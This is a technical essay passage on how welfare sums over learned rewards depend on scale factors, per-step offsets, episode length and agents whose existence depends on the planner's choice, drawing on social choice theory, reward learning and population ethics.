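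Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based only on people's orderings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions without making one person a dictator. Sen showed that measuring each person's strength of preference does not avoid this result if each person's measurements can be multiplied by a separate factor, because the measurements then cannot be compared between people.

Sen also worked out a position between full comparability and none. His example was Nero, who enjoyed himself while Rome burned. We can say that total welfare fell without knowing exactly how Nero's pleasure compares with each Roman's suffering, because the total falls for every ratio we would take seriously. Similarly, if a planner knows only that Ben's factor relative to Ann's is between 0.7 and 1.4, the planner can choose left, which has the higher sum across that range. If the range extends to 2, the planner can't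 decide this way.

### Robbins and Harsanyi on comparing people

People have long disputed whether anyone can know even a range. Lionel Robbins, in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), accepted that we can observe a person preferring one thing to another, but denied that any observation could establish how large one person's satisfaction is compared with another's. In a 1938 comment, he described an official in India who tried to explain utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable nearby. Robbins had no sympathy for this view, but he could not see how to refute it scientifically. He was willing to count people equally, and he thought the justification was ethical.

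The Brahmin's claim is a scale factor of 10. Nothing in how the two men choose for themselves would contradict it.

Harsanyi replied, in the 1955 paper that contains his theorem, that people compare others' satisfactions all the time by imagining themselves in another person's place with that person's tastes and upbringing. He saw two difficulties with such comparisons. The psychological difficulty is that we may not know enough about how temperament and circumstances affect what people feel, which makes comparisons fallible, as many factual judgements are. The metaphysical difficulty is that two people who are alike in everything we can observe might still differ inwardly. Harsanyi thought that assuming such a hidden difference was unwarranted and contrary to ordinary scientific practice.

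This seems a good answer to the Brahmin, if the only difference he can point to is unobservable. It helps less with Ann and Ben, because they make different choices and the principle that similar people feel similarly does not apply directly. The planner needs some general knowledge of how tastes and circumstances relate to satisfaction, and Robbins would ask how anyone could have tested that knowledge without already comparing people. I think the planner can learn something without settling this dispute, because both sides agree about the data at issue. Harsanyi never claimed that each person's choices alone determine the ratio between their units. A planner who has only those choices is in the position Robbins described, and has to find the ratio elsewhere or assume one.

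### Where a learned scale comes from

In practice a planner who fits a reward function gets numbers of a definite size, and it is worth asking what determined that size. Under the Boltzmann choice model, a person who compares two options that differ in value by $\Delta$ picks the better one with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta\Delta.$$

We can infer only the left-hand side of the second equation from the choices. Someone who cares a lot but chooses carelessly can produce the same choice frequencies as someone who cares little but chooses carefully.

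Most programs that learn rewards from comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model, which is this formula with $\beta$ set to 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it from a more general model of noisy rewards by assuming, among other things, that the spread of the noise equals one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that comparisons constrain only differences in reward, so adding a constant to the rewards of all the answers to one question doesn't change the fit, and a raw score is not an absolute utility. Adding such a constant doesn't change how a welfare sum ranks those answers, but changing the unit of one agent's reward can, and the choice of $\beta$ sets that unit.

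Suppose two people care equally about a decision, but one picks the better option 95% of the time and the other 73% of the time. With $\beta$ set to 1 for both, the learned reward gap between the options is $\log(0.95/0.05)=2.94$ for the first person and $\log(0.73/0.27)=0.99$ for the second. A planner who adds these rewards counts the first person almost three times as much, perhaps only because the second was tired or in a hurry.

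A smaller change than that is enough to alter the planner's route. With $\beta=1$ for both Ann and Ben, the planner recovers their true stakes of 3 and 2. If Ann is a little distracted, so that her $\beta$ is 0.6, she goes left 86% of the time instead of 95%. Her learned stake is then 1.8, and the planner goes right. When two people want opposite things and there are only two options, a planner that adds up their learned stakes sides with whoever chooses more consistently.

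Is consistency evidence of caring? Researchers answer differently, depending on what they take people to have in common. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, train a simulated robot on comparisons from several annotators. They put a multiplier $\alpha_j$ on each one, so that annotator $j$ prefers the first of two trajectories with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_j\Delta R}}.$$

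They interpret $\alpha_j$ as trustworthiness. A value near zero means that the annotator answers at random, and a negative value means that the answers are systematically reversed. This interpretation makes sense because they assume that all annotators judge by one shared reward. The annotators then face the same $\Delta R$, so differences in how consistently they answer must come from the annotators themselves. Ann and Ben have separate rewards, so the same multiplier on Ben's reward could mean either that he is more reliable than Ann or that he has more at stake.

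Aouad and colleagues take the opposite view of consistency. Their users have different utilities, but every user's choices contain noise of the same spread, so a user who chooses more consistently is one who cares more. They also set the utility of one reference option to zero for everybody. This shared zero is harmless to the average, but the assumption of equal noise is what compares utility between people. The economist Francis Edgeworth made a similar comparison in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), where he counted the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice as equal for everyone.

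Given that assumption, they show that the usual method, which fits one utility function to everyone's pooled comparisons, weights users incorrectly. If the differences between the compared options' features follow a normal distribution, the fitted utility function points in the same direction as a weighted average of users' preferences, where each user's weight is the average variance of their choices. A user who picks one option with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$ and zero when the choice is certain. The method therefore gives the least weight to users with the strongest preferences, and in the limit ignores them.

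If half of a group chooses left 95% of the time and the other half chooses right 73% of the time, their learned gaps in favour of left average $(2.94-0.99)/2$, or about 0.97. But 61% of their pooled choices are for left, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.45. A group in which everybody had a gap of 0.45 would produce the same pooled data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result by Qin and colleagues that when annotators differ, pairwise choices alone cannot identify how preferences are spread among them, and rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

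Aouad and colleagues propose a different way to fit the utility function, called the sign estimator. It chooses the function that agrees with the most individual comparisons, regardless of how confident the predictions are. They prove that this recovers the ranking given by the average utility if users' utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average, because the majority then prefers the option with the higher average utility. The method recovers the average only up to a positive multiple, but this doesn't change the ranking because the same factor multiplies every option's average utility.

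The symmetry condition matters because it rules out minorities with strong preferences. In the paper's earlier example of a mild majority and a strongly opposed minority, the sign estimator would also choose the wrong option, because most comparisons still favour that option.

They tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to a long survey, and about 44,000 pairs of answers from a language model. Although symmetry did not hold exactly, the angle between the learned preferences and the true average fell from 63° to 41°, and the rate of disagreement with that average fell from about 12% to 8%. The "true" preferences came from asking GPT-4o-mini how likely each simulated person was to prefer each answer, so a person counted as caring more when GPT-4o-mini gave a more extreme probability. The experiment is good evidence that the sign estimator averages such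 numbers better than the usual method, but it can't show whether the numbers are comparable between people.

Wojtowicz and colleagues fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices in four sets of real data, rather than pooling people, so they also estimate the length of each person's preference vector. In their data on trolley problems and on language-model answers, people often disagree about whether a feature should count for or against an option. In the data on allocating kidneys and donated food, people largely agree on the direction but differ in how much weight they give it. Those differences in weight may reflect how strongly people hold their views or how carefully they answer. Repeating questions does not separate these explanations. In the kidney data, people changed their answer on 6.9% of repeated questions, which they might do out of carelessness or because the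 two patients seemed about equally deserving.

The number of answers can also affect the gap. A person who always gives the same answer to the same question would get an infinitely large gap, so programs usually subtract a penalty for large values. With a common penalty of $\theta^2/2$ for a gap of $\theta$, a person who gives twenty identical answers gets a gap of about 2.1, while one who gives two hundred gets about 3.9, perhaps only because the second person had more time to answer.

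If people know how the planner uses their answers, they may also gain by lying about scale. Ben can get the right-hand route by reporting rewards twice as large as his real ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a family of voting rules removes this incentive. Under these rules, the decision on each question depends only on which side each person favours, not on how strongly. One such rule is to pick a person at random and follow that person's preference. For Ann and Ben, the planner would then choose the left-hand route half of the time, and the sum would average 3.5 instead of 4. In principle, the loss can be almost total when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. In the four data sets, it ranged from 16% of the achievable gain over random choices, for kidneys, to 42% for trolley problems. Those percentages are themselves calculated in the fitted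 units.

### Replacing returns with ranks

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia conclude that a planner should not add rewards, because the sum is "sensitive to affine transformations of rewards". Their example is doubling one agent's reward, which changes the sum but not that agent's best policy.

Their alternative uses only the order in which each agent ranks policies. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, which makes it impractical to list them all and hold a vote, so they describe each policy by its occupancy, the share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. The occupancies of all policies form a solid shape with flat sides. An agent's rank for a policy is the fraction of this shape's volume that the agent likes less than that policy, which is also the probability that the agent prefers the policy to one drawn at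 random. Multiplying the agent's reward by $k$ doesn't change this rank.

The planner can then apply voting rules to the ranks. The Borda rule adds up the ranks. The max-quantile rule makes the lowest rank as high as possible. The paper proves that there is always a policy that gives every agent a rank of at least $1/e$, or about 37%.

Suppose the planner sends Ann and Ben out every day, and sends them left on a share $p$ of the days. Ann prefers this to a randomly chosen share with probability $p$, and Ben does with probability $1-p$. These probabilities add up to 1 for every $p$, so all policies tie on the Borda total. The max-quantile rule sends them each way equally often, for an average sum of 3.5. Both rules are meant to ignore that Ann loses 3 and Ben gains 2 when they go right instead of left, but a planner with good reason to believe those numbers would be discarding information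 by using either rule.

Ranks also depend on how the planner lists the options. If the planner adds a second road on the left that is exactly like the first for both people, a random policy splits its days among three roads and goes left more often. Its share of days on the left is below $p$ with probability $p^2$, so Ann's rank becomes $p^2$ and Ben's becomes $1-p^2$. The max-quantile rule equalises these by going left about 71% of the time, although the new road gives nobody a new outcome. Such duplicates do not affect the welfare sum.

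In the experiments in *Policy Aggregation*, an inspector can monitor at most one of five warehouses at a time. An unmonitored warehouse may become risky and then have an incident. Each agent cares about certain warehouses, and the experimenters multiplied each agent's penalties for incidents by a random factor, between 0.25 and 5 when there were five agents. They then rescaled each agent's return so that its worst policy scored 0 and its best scored 1, and measured how evenly each rule distributed these returns. Here are the results for five agents who each cared about one warehouse. A lower Gini index means less inequality, and Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the rescaled returns.

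| Rule | Gini index | Nash welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest sum | 0.439 | 0.050 |
| Best for the worst-off agent | 0.286 | 0.221 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 |

The highest sum came from almost ignoring one agent. With ten agents who each cared about a random set of warehouses, the differences were smaller, with a Gini index of 0.202 for the highest sum and 0.063 for max-quantile. Random scale factors can distort a sum in this way, but whether that counts against the sum depends on what the factors represent. If they are an artefact of inference, it is right to remove them by rescaling every return to run from 0 to 1 before judging the rules. If an agent with a factor of 0.25 really does care a twentieth as much as one with a factor of 5, a utilitarian would want that agent to get less.

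The objection in *Policy Aggregation* also covers more than it should. An affine transformation, $a_iR_i+b_i$, has a constant as well as a multiplier. In the paper's model an agent's expected return is the average of its rewards, weighted by the policy's occupancy $d_\pi$:

$$J_i(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)R_i(s,a),\qquad \sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)=1.$$

After the transformation, the welfare sum is

$$\sum_i\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\big[a_iR_i(s,a)+b_i\big]=\sum_ia_iJ_i(\pi)+\sum_ib_i.$$

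The constants add $\sum_ib_i$ to the welfare sum under every policy, because the occupancies sum to one. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia use the same fact to show that adding a constant to an agent's reward doesn't change how that agent ranks policies. It doesn't change the planner's ranking either, so in their setting only the multipliers can change which policy has the highest sum. The task in their model never ends, so no policy can collect a constant more often than another.

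## Adding a constant to every step when episodes can differ in length

In a task that never ends, adding $c$ to Ben's reward at every step raises his return by

$$c+\gamma c+\gamma^2c+\cdots=\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

whatever the planner does. With $c=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$ that is 10 under every policy, so the planner's ranking stays the same. A task that always lasts exactly $T$ steps is just as safe. Without discounting, Ben gains $cT$ under every policy. On the two-step routes, the sums become $4+2c$ and $3+2c$, and left still leads by 1.

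Both of these offsets are potential shaping in disguise. In the endless task, give every state the potential $-c/(1-\gamma)$. Shaping then adds

$$\gamma\cdot\frac{-c}{1-\gamma}+\frac{c}{1-\gamma}=\frac{c(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma}=c$$

to every step. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, use this identity to apply what is known about shaping to constant shifts of reward.

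The formula breaks down at $\gamma=1$, but in a task of fixed length the potential can depend on the time step instead. Let $\Phi_t=c(t-T)$. Each step then adds

$$\Phi_{t+1}-\Phi_t=c(t+1-T)-c(t-T)=c.$$

This potential starts at $-cT$ and reaches zero exactly when the episode ends, so the return shift is $cT$, as before. (With discounting, $\Phi_t=-c(1-\gamma^{T-t})/(1-\gamma)$ does the same job.)

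### When the policy decides how long an episode lasts

Now let $N$ be the number of steps before the episode ends, and suppose that it depends on the policy. The return shift is

$$D(\pi)=c\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\Big]=c\,L(\pi),\qquad L(\pi)=\frac{1-\mathbb{E}[\gamma^N]}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $L(\pi)$ is the expected discounted number of steps, which equals the average episode length when $\gamma=1$. With discounting, policies with the same average length can have different $L$. At $\gamma=0.9$, an episode that always lasts four steps has $L=3.44$, while one that is equally likely to last two or six steps has $L=3.29$.

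When episodes can differ in length, adding a constant $c$ to every step is no longer equivalent to potential shaping. A potential must be zero at terminal states, so one that equals $-c/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere else adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the reward at the final step, whereas the constant offset adds only $c$. The time-dependent potential also fails, because it must reach zero at step $T$ and episodes no longer share a single $T$. No other potential works, since potential shaping shifts every policy's return equally and this offset does not.

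Suppose the right-hand route now takes four steps instead of two, with everyone's total reward unchanged, and the planner's version of Ben's reward adds $c$ at every step. There is no discounting.

| | Left, two steps | Right, four steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann's return | 4 | 1 |
| Ben's return | $2c$ | $2+4c$ |
| Welfare sum | $4+2c$ | $3+4c$ |

Right wins once $c$ exceeds 0.5. At $c=1$ it leads by 7 to 6.

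Ben prefers right whenever $2+4c>2c$, which holds for every $c$ above −1. A planner who tests the inferred reward by checking whether it predicts Ben's choice will therefore find no error at $c=1$ or $c=100$.

A planner can learn more from noisy choices, provided that Ben made them between routes of different lengths. In the Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$, he goes right with probability $1/(1+e^{-(2+2c)})$, which is 88% at $c=0$ and 98% at $c=1$. A planner who knows $\beta$ can therefore work out $c$ from his choices between these two routes. But if the planner observed Ben when both routes took two steps, $c$ cancelled, and he went right 88% of the time whatever its value. The planner then has a reward function that fits those choices perfectly but contains an arbitrary constant, which matters once the routes differ in length.

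An offset can be correct. Since the reward after the end is zero, a positive $c$ means that a step of the journey is better for Ben than having the journey over. If he actually enjoys each step by 1, the right-hand route has the higher true total, and the planner should take it. But observations of equal-length episodes fit equally well whether Ben enjoys each step or is indifferent to it.

### A correction on the last step

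Someone who adds an offset deliberately can make it safe. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) starts from a technique that speeds up learning by subtracting an estimate $b$ of the average reward from every reward. In endless tasks, this does not change the ranking of policies. In tasks that can end, subtracting a large enough constant makes it best to finish as soon as possible, and adding a large enough one makes it best to prolong the episode.

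Their solution is to use the constant potential $b/(1-\gamma)$ and set it to zero at terminal states. The amount added to each reward is then

$$F(s,s')=\begin{cases}-\dfrac{b}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal,}\\[2mm] -b & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An episode of $N$ steps has $N-1$ ordinary steps and one final step, so these amounts add up to

$$-b\,\frac{1-\gamma^{N-1}}{1-\gamma}-\gamma^{N-1}\frac{b}{1-\gamma}=-\frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

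The result no longer depends on the length $N$. The single amount added at the end replaces all the offsets the agent would have received by staying in the terminal state forever.

An offset that adds $c$ corresponds to $b=-c$. Suppose everyone discounts at 0.9, Ann and Ben receive their real rewards on the last step of either route, and Ben's offset is 1.

| Welfare sum | Left, two steps | Right, four steps |
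| --- | --- | --- |
| No offset | 3.60 | 2.19 |
| 1 added to each of Ben's steps | 5.50 | 5.63 |
| Same, but 10 added on the last step | 13.60 | 12.19 |

The plain offset makes the planner go right. The lump sum of 10 on the last step restores the original lead, because Ben now gains 10 either way, from $1+0.9\times10$ on the left and $1+0.9+0.81+0.729\times10$ on the right.

Without discounting, the lump sum would be infinite. De Asis and colleagues therefore give a second version with the potential $b$ instead of $b/(1-\gamma)$. It subtracts $(1-\gamma)b$ on ordinary steps and $b$ on the last one. At $\gamma=1$, this leaves only a single reward of $-b$ at the end of every episode, which is harmless but no longer a per-step offset. When $\gamma=1$ and an agent can return to a state it has left, no potential on states can add a nonzero $c$ to every ordinary step, because the shaping rewards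 around a loop must sum to zero.

De Asis and colleagues tested whether centring rewards in this way helps a program learn. On a 10-by-10 grid where every step gave a reward of −1, the program learned much faster with centring than the same algorithm did without it. On a grid that gave a reward only at the goal, the two performed about the same. Centring improved results in four of five small video games, and the methods performed equally well in the fifth, Breakout. Among five simulated robots, centring helped considerably with two and did no harm with the others. It also helped a simulated arm that lost 1 point per step until it reached a target.

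The tuned centred version was never worse than the ordinary algorithm, as expected, because setting its extra parameter to zero gives back that algorithm. The comparisons with uncentred learning and another normalisation method are evidence about speed. The claim that the ranking of policies stays the same depends on the algebra above.

Learners can still struggle with the lump sum because of its size. At $\gamma=0.99$, an offset of 1 requires a lump sum of 100. Müller and Kudenko warn that a lump sum this large can make a learner rush towards any ending it has found, or avoid all of them, before it has learned what they are worth. A planner who calculates the best joint policy directly does not have this problem, but needs to know $b$ to make the correction. De Asis and colleagues know $b$ because their algorithm subtracts it, whereas nobody has told the planner how much of Ben's inferred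 reward is offset.

### How the fault appeared in reward learning

Researchers training single agents ran into this difficulty in the late 2010s. Generative adversarial imitation learning, a popular method at the time, trained a classifier to tell an expert's actions from a learner's. The classifier gave each action a probability $D$ of having come from the expert, and the learner's reward increased with $D$. Some programs used $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward, which is never negative, and others used $\log D$, which is never positive. Both rewards were usually zero after an episode ended, often without the programmer having chosen this.

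Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed what the first formula does with a task of three states. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A learner could instead go from the first state to the second, back to the first, to the second again and only then to the goal. The first kind of move makes up half of both paths, so the best classifier gives it $D=1/2$. The final move makes up half of the expert's path and a quarter of the learner's, which gives $D=2/3$. With logarithms to base 10, the rewards are about 0.30 and 0.48, and the backward move earns nothing because the expert never makes it. At $\gamma=0.99$ the expert's path is worth

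$$0.30+0.99\times0.48\approx0.77,$$

and the looping path is worth

$$0.30+0+0.99^2\times0.30+0.99^3\times0.48\approx1.06.$$

So the learner does better by going round once more, although the classifier is working perfectly.

They fixed the classifier's output at 0.5 for every action, so the learner's entire reward was a positive constant per step. They then used it to train Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it gets into a bad position. The robot scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, without any demonstrations. Staying upright is a large part of the task in Hopper, so the effect of an offset alone can be mistaken for that of a learned reward. The same formula failed completely on tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block as fast as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations.

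Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by learning a reward $r_{\text{end}}$ for the terminal state as well, so that the last step is worth

$$r(s_T,a_T)+\frac{\gamma\,r_{\text{end}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

If every learned reward, including $r_{\text{end}}$, contains a constant $c$, that constant contributes $c+\gamma c/(1-\gamma)=c/(1-\gamma)$ here. This is the lump sum that De Asis and colleagues later derived from potential shaping. Kostrikov and colleagues found the closed formula unstable in practice and instead had the program learn from explicit steps inside the terminal state.

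Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, called the two faults survival bias and termination bias. They showed how easily survival bias arises with an ideal classifier, which pays $R$ for the expert's action and nothing for any other. One step from the goal, the learner can finish and collect $R$. Or it can make a wrong move, then a right one, and alternate forever, which is worth

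$$\gamma R+\gamma^3R+\gamma^5R+\cdots=\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Looping is better whenever $\gamma>1-\gamma^2$, that is, for any $\gamma$ above about 0.618. Most programs use values close to 1.

They also criticised the learned terminal reward because it gives every ending the same value. In one of their tasks, the agent should open a red door and then a blue one, but the episode ends when the blue door opens, whether or not the red one is open. Their version of the method converged on poor policies in tasks like this. The criticism is fair if the goal is to learn what the expert wanted, though it rests on three runs per condition. Cancelling a constant, however, requires the same value at every ending, and the ordinary rewards can still reflect any real difference between the endings.

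Jena and colleagues preferred the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which is symmetric around zero and can take either sign. But Kostrikov and colleagues had already pointed out that early in training the classifier easily recognises the learner, so most rewards are negative, and the learner may discover that ending the episode stops them.

The direction of the bias could even depend on the implementation. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tests in which an agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. Every step is worth +1 in the first test and −1 in the second. Two implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning matched the expert on the first test and did worse than random on the second. A third implementation of the same method succeeded on the second and failed on the first.

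A method can look better than it is because its bias suits the task. In *SQIL*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) compared the original method with the repaired one on Atari games. The original did better in Breakout and Space Invaders, where the program treated each lost life as an ending. They suggest that the frequent endings strengthened its bias towards survival, which helps in those games. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for this kind of learning, a program can solve two standard tasks, balancing a pole and driving a car up a hill, by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. By default, the library blocks most of its reward-learning methods from training on episodes of varying length.

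Fixed-length episodes make tests fairer, but they also hide the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) describes this for rewards learned from people's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour. The two stretches compared have the same number of steps, so adding $c$ to every step raises both totals equally and leaves the predicted preference unchanged. Every value of $c$ therefore fits the data equally well, and the training procedure determines which one is learned.

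In an undiscounted task, the choice of constant can decide whether the agent ever stops. If some loop has a positive total reward, the agent gets more by repeating it forever than by finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the agent has to finish. Knox and colleagues used this to predict when treating a learned function as a reward would do better or worse than taking the action with the highest learned value. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, and the prediction was correct in 73 of those 75.

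As a partial remedy, they let the compared stretches run past the end of an episode, with zero reward for the extra steps. Suppose one stretch has three real steps, and the other has one real step and two after the end. An offset now adds $3c$ to the first and $c$ to the second, so the comparison gives information about $c$. This moved the learned values in the right direction, but Knox and colleagues caution that an arbitrary bias for or against ending the episode often remained.

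The problem also occurs when language models write the reward functions. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that per-step bonuses can favour longer trajectories or delay the end of a task.

### Offsets in a sum

Each of these experiments had a single agent, so any damage from the constant showed in that agent's behaviour. The constant reward in Hopper made the agent stay upright, and a learner that loops is easy to spot. With several agents, the planner can make the wrong choice even when each inferred reward still correctly predicts its agent's behaviour.

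Suppose that all the agents stay for the whole episode, and let agent $i$ have offset $c_i$. The welfare sum becomes

$$W'(\pi)=W(\pi)+C\,L(\pi),\qquad C=\sum_i c_i.$$

The planner therefore behaves as if each step added one bonus of $C$, regardless of whose reward the bonus came from. Adding $c$ to Ann's reward instead of Ben's would give the same totals of $4+2c$ and $3+4c$.

If 0.3 is now added to each of their rewards at every step, again without discounting, Ann's returns are 4.6 on the left and 2.2 on the right, so she still prefers left. Ben's are 0.6 and 3.2, so he still prefers right. But the sums are 5.2 on the left and 5.4 on the right, so the planner switches from left to right.

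An offset changes an agent's own choice only when its total over the extra steps outweighs the agent's whole stake. Ann's stake is 3 and the right-hand route is two steps longer, so she would switch at an offset of 1.5. The planner's margin is only 1, because Ben's gain cancels most of Ann's loss, so the planner switches when the agents' offsets add up to 0.5. The more evenly opposed people are, the smaller this margin is compared with their stakes, and the less we can tell from their choices whether the sum is safe.

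In a larger group, the offsets partly cancel only if they differ in sign. With 500 people like Ann and 500 like Ben, left should win by 500. If everyone's offset is 0.3, the longer route gains $2\times300=600$, so right wins. A learning method whose rewards are always positive could produce errors in the same direction for everyone. If the offsets are instead independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3, their total is typically around 9.5, which moves the margin by about 19.

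Offsets can also cancel. If we add 5 to each of Ann's steps and subtract 5 from each of Ben's, Ann's returns become 14 on the left and 21 on the right, while Ben's become −10 and −18. Each agent now prefers the other route, but the sums are still 4 and 3, so the planner still goes left. Checking whether each agent's own best policy has survived can therefore flag a change that doesn't affect the planner's choice, as well as miss one that does.

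Loops make the danger more serious. Suppose the planner can also keep Ann and Ben waiting at the start, which costs each of them 0.4 per step. Adding 1 to Ben's reward at every step turns his −0.4 into 0.6. With Ann's −0.4 included, each step of waiting now appears to gain 0.2, so an undiscounted planner never lets them leave, even though Ann would have set off at once.

Extending every episode to the same length with zero rewards does not help, because the agents already receive zero after the end. The planner could instead infer a terminal reward for each agent, as Kostrikov and colleagues did for one, and include it in the sum. A constant $c_i$ added to all of agent $i$'s rewards, including the terminal one, then shifts the discounted return by $c_i/(1-\gamma)$ under every policy, so the planner need not know $c_i$. But the planner must learn how each agent values the end compared with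 another step, which requires evidence from choices that affect an episode's length.

Without such evidence, the planner can still work with a range of possible offsets. In the undiscounted example, left is safe as long as the offsets total less than 0.5, however that total is split between Ann and Ben.

The division does matter if agents leave at different times. Agent $i$'s offset $c_i$ is then multiplied by $L_i(\pi)$, the expected discounted number of steps the agent spends in the episode, so the total shift is $\sum_i c_iL_i(\pi)$. Suppose Ann gets off after two steps on either route, and Ben stays on for all four on the right. Her offset adds the same amount to both routes, so only his can affect the choice. If hers is −5 and his is 5, they no longer cancel, and the sums are 4 on the left and $3-10+20=13$ on the right. An agent who never exists under some policies has $L_i=0$ there,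 so that agent's offset can change the planner's choice even in a task of fixed length.

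## Agents whose existence depends on the choice

Some choices determine who will ever live. Suppose Ann and Ben have a total return of 10 between them. Creating a third person, Cal, would lower Ann and Ben's total to 9.5 and give Cal a return of 1.

| | Without Cal | With Cal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann and Ben together | 10 | 9.5 |
| Cal | none | 1 |
| Welfare sum | 10 | 10.5 |

The planner creates Cal because the welfare sum is 10.5 with him and 10 without him. If we lower Cal's return by 1, the sum with him falls to 9.5 and the sum without him stays at 10, so the planner doesn't create him. If we lower Ann's return by 1 instead, both sums fall by 1, because Ann exists whether or not Cal does. The sum is then 9.5 with Cal and 9 without him, so the planner still creates him.

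In general, suppose that the planner's version of agent $i$'s return is too high by a constant $k_i$, and let $q_i(\pi)$ be the probability that agent $i$ ever exists under policy $\pi$. The return shift is

$$D_i(\pi)=k_i\,q_i(\pi).$$

This is harmless if $q_i$ is the same for every policy, as it is for everyone in a fixed population. Sen's result that each person's utility can contain a separate constant relies on this condition. The condition fails when people's identities depend on the policy, even if their number is fixed. If the planner must create either Cal, with a return of 1, or Dee, with a return of 2, overstating only Cal's return by 2 makes the planner wrongly choose Cal. The same error in both returns would cancel in this choice, but not in the choice between creating Cal and creating nobody.

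Harsanyi assumed a fixed population in his argument for adding utilities. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) extends his theorem to populations that vary, without assuming expected utility theory. The result is a family of principles, the simplest of which ranks options by their expected total utility. A planner who applies it still has to know what kind of life counts as zero utility.

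### Why Cal's choices don't reveal his zero

Suppose that Cal, once he exists, can become a baker, with a return of 1, or a sailor, with a return of −2. He exists under both options, so adding the same constant to both returns doesn't change the difference between them, just as it didn't for Ann's two routes.

Choices about whether to go on living don't remove this constant either. As with Ben's offset on routes of different lengths, they can show how Cal values another step compared with stopping, but a constant he receives once, at the start of his life, is in his return either way. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) similarly argue in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* that a person can gain by surviving an illness, which changes the length of a life, but not by coming into existence, because people who don't exist have no interests. On this view, the empty entry in Cal's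 row doesn't mean that he would receive a return of zero by not existing.

They place the zero at a neutral life, one that is as good for the person as a life without any experiences. This level separates lives worth living from those that are not. If Cal's inferred return as a baker is $1+k$ and the inferred return of a neutral life is $k$, the planner can subtract the second from the first and get 1, whatever $k$ is. To do this, the planner needs evidence about how Cal would compare his life with one that contained no experiences, which is hard to get by watching him work.

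### Shaping that starts at Cal's first state

Potential shaping left the planner's choice alone because every policy had the same starting distribution. Cal's life starts later, and only under some policies. Suppose that he first exists at step $\tau$, in state $b$, and that the planner counts his rewards from there until a terminal state at step $T$. The potentials between those two steps cancel as before, so the shaping rewards add up to

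$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\gamma^\tau\Phi(b)=-\gamma^\tau\Phi(b).$$

The changes to Cal's rewards shift his return by $-\gamma^\tau\Phi(b)$ in futures that contain him and by zero in futures where the planner never creates him. With $\Phi(b)=1$ and no discounting, Cal's return drops from 1 to 0, and the planner wrongly leaves him out.

With discounting, the size of the error depends on when Cal arrives. Suppose the table's figures are already discounted, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\Phi(b)=1$. If Cal arrives at step 5, the shift is −0.59, which exceeds the margin of 0.5 and reverses the planner's choice to create him. If he arrives at step 7, the shift is −0.48, and the planner still creates him.

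Someone who knows the potential can repair this by setting $\Phi$ to zero in every state where Cal does not exist, and by counting the step that brings him into existence. That step happens at time $\tau-1$ and adds

$$\gamma^{\tau-1}\big[\gamma\Phi(b)-0\big]=\gamma^\tau\Phi(b),$$

which cancels the shift exactly. In the undiscounted example, Cal gets 1 on entering $b$ and loses 1 over the rest of his life, so his return is 1 again. If he can leave before the others do, the planner must also count the step out of existence, with zero potential on the other side. The state must record whether Cal exists, since otherwise $\Phi$ cannot take different values with and without him.

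A planner who has inferred Cal's reward from his behaviour can't make this repair. Cal made no choices before he existed, so his behaviour gives no information about the reward for the step into $b$, and the planner doesn't know the value of $\Phi(b)$ to add there. When a person might never exist, a hidden potential can therefore change how the welfare sum ranks the options, just as an unknown constant in that person's return can.

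A hidden potential can lead the planner to the wrong choice even if Cal is certain to exist. Suppose the planner chooses where Cal is born, and Cal's return would be 3 in a town and 2 in the country. If the hidden potential is 2 at the first state in the town and 0 at the first state in the country, the inferred returns are 1 and 2, so the planner picks the country. The potential doesn't affect Cal's choices after birth, so they wouldn't reveal the error. His preferences between lotteries would reveal it only if the lotteries covered lives that began in both places.

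### Total, critical-level and average views

Population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different people in them, offers several ways to count a new life. Total utilitarianism sets the neutral life at zero and adds up the returns of everyone who ever lives. Critical-level utilitarianism, which Blackorby and Donaldson introduced in 1984, first subtracts a fixed number $\alpha$ from each person's return:

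$$\sum_i (u_i-\alpha).$$

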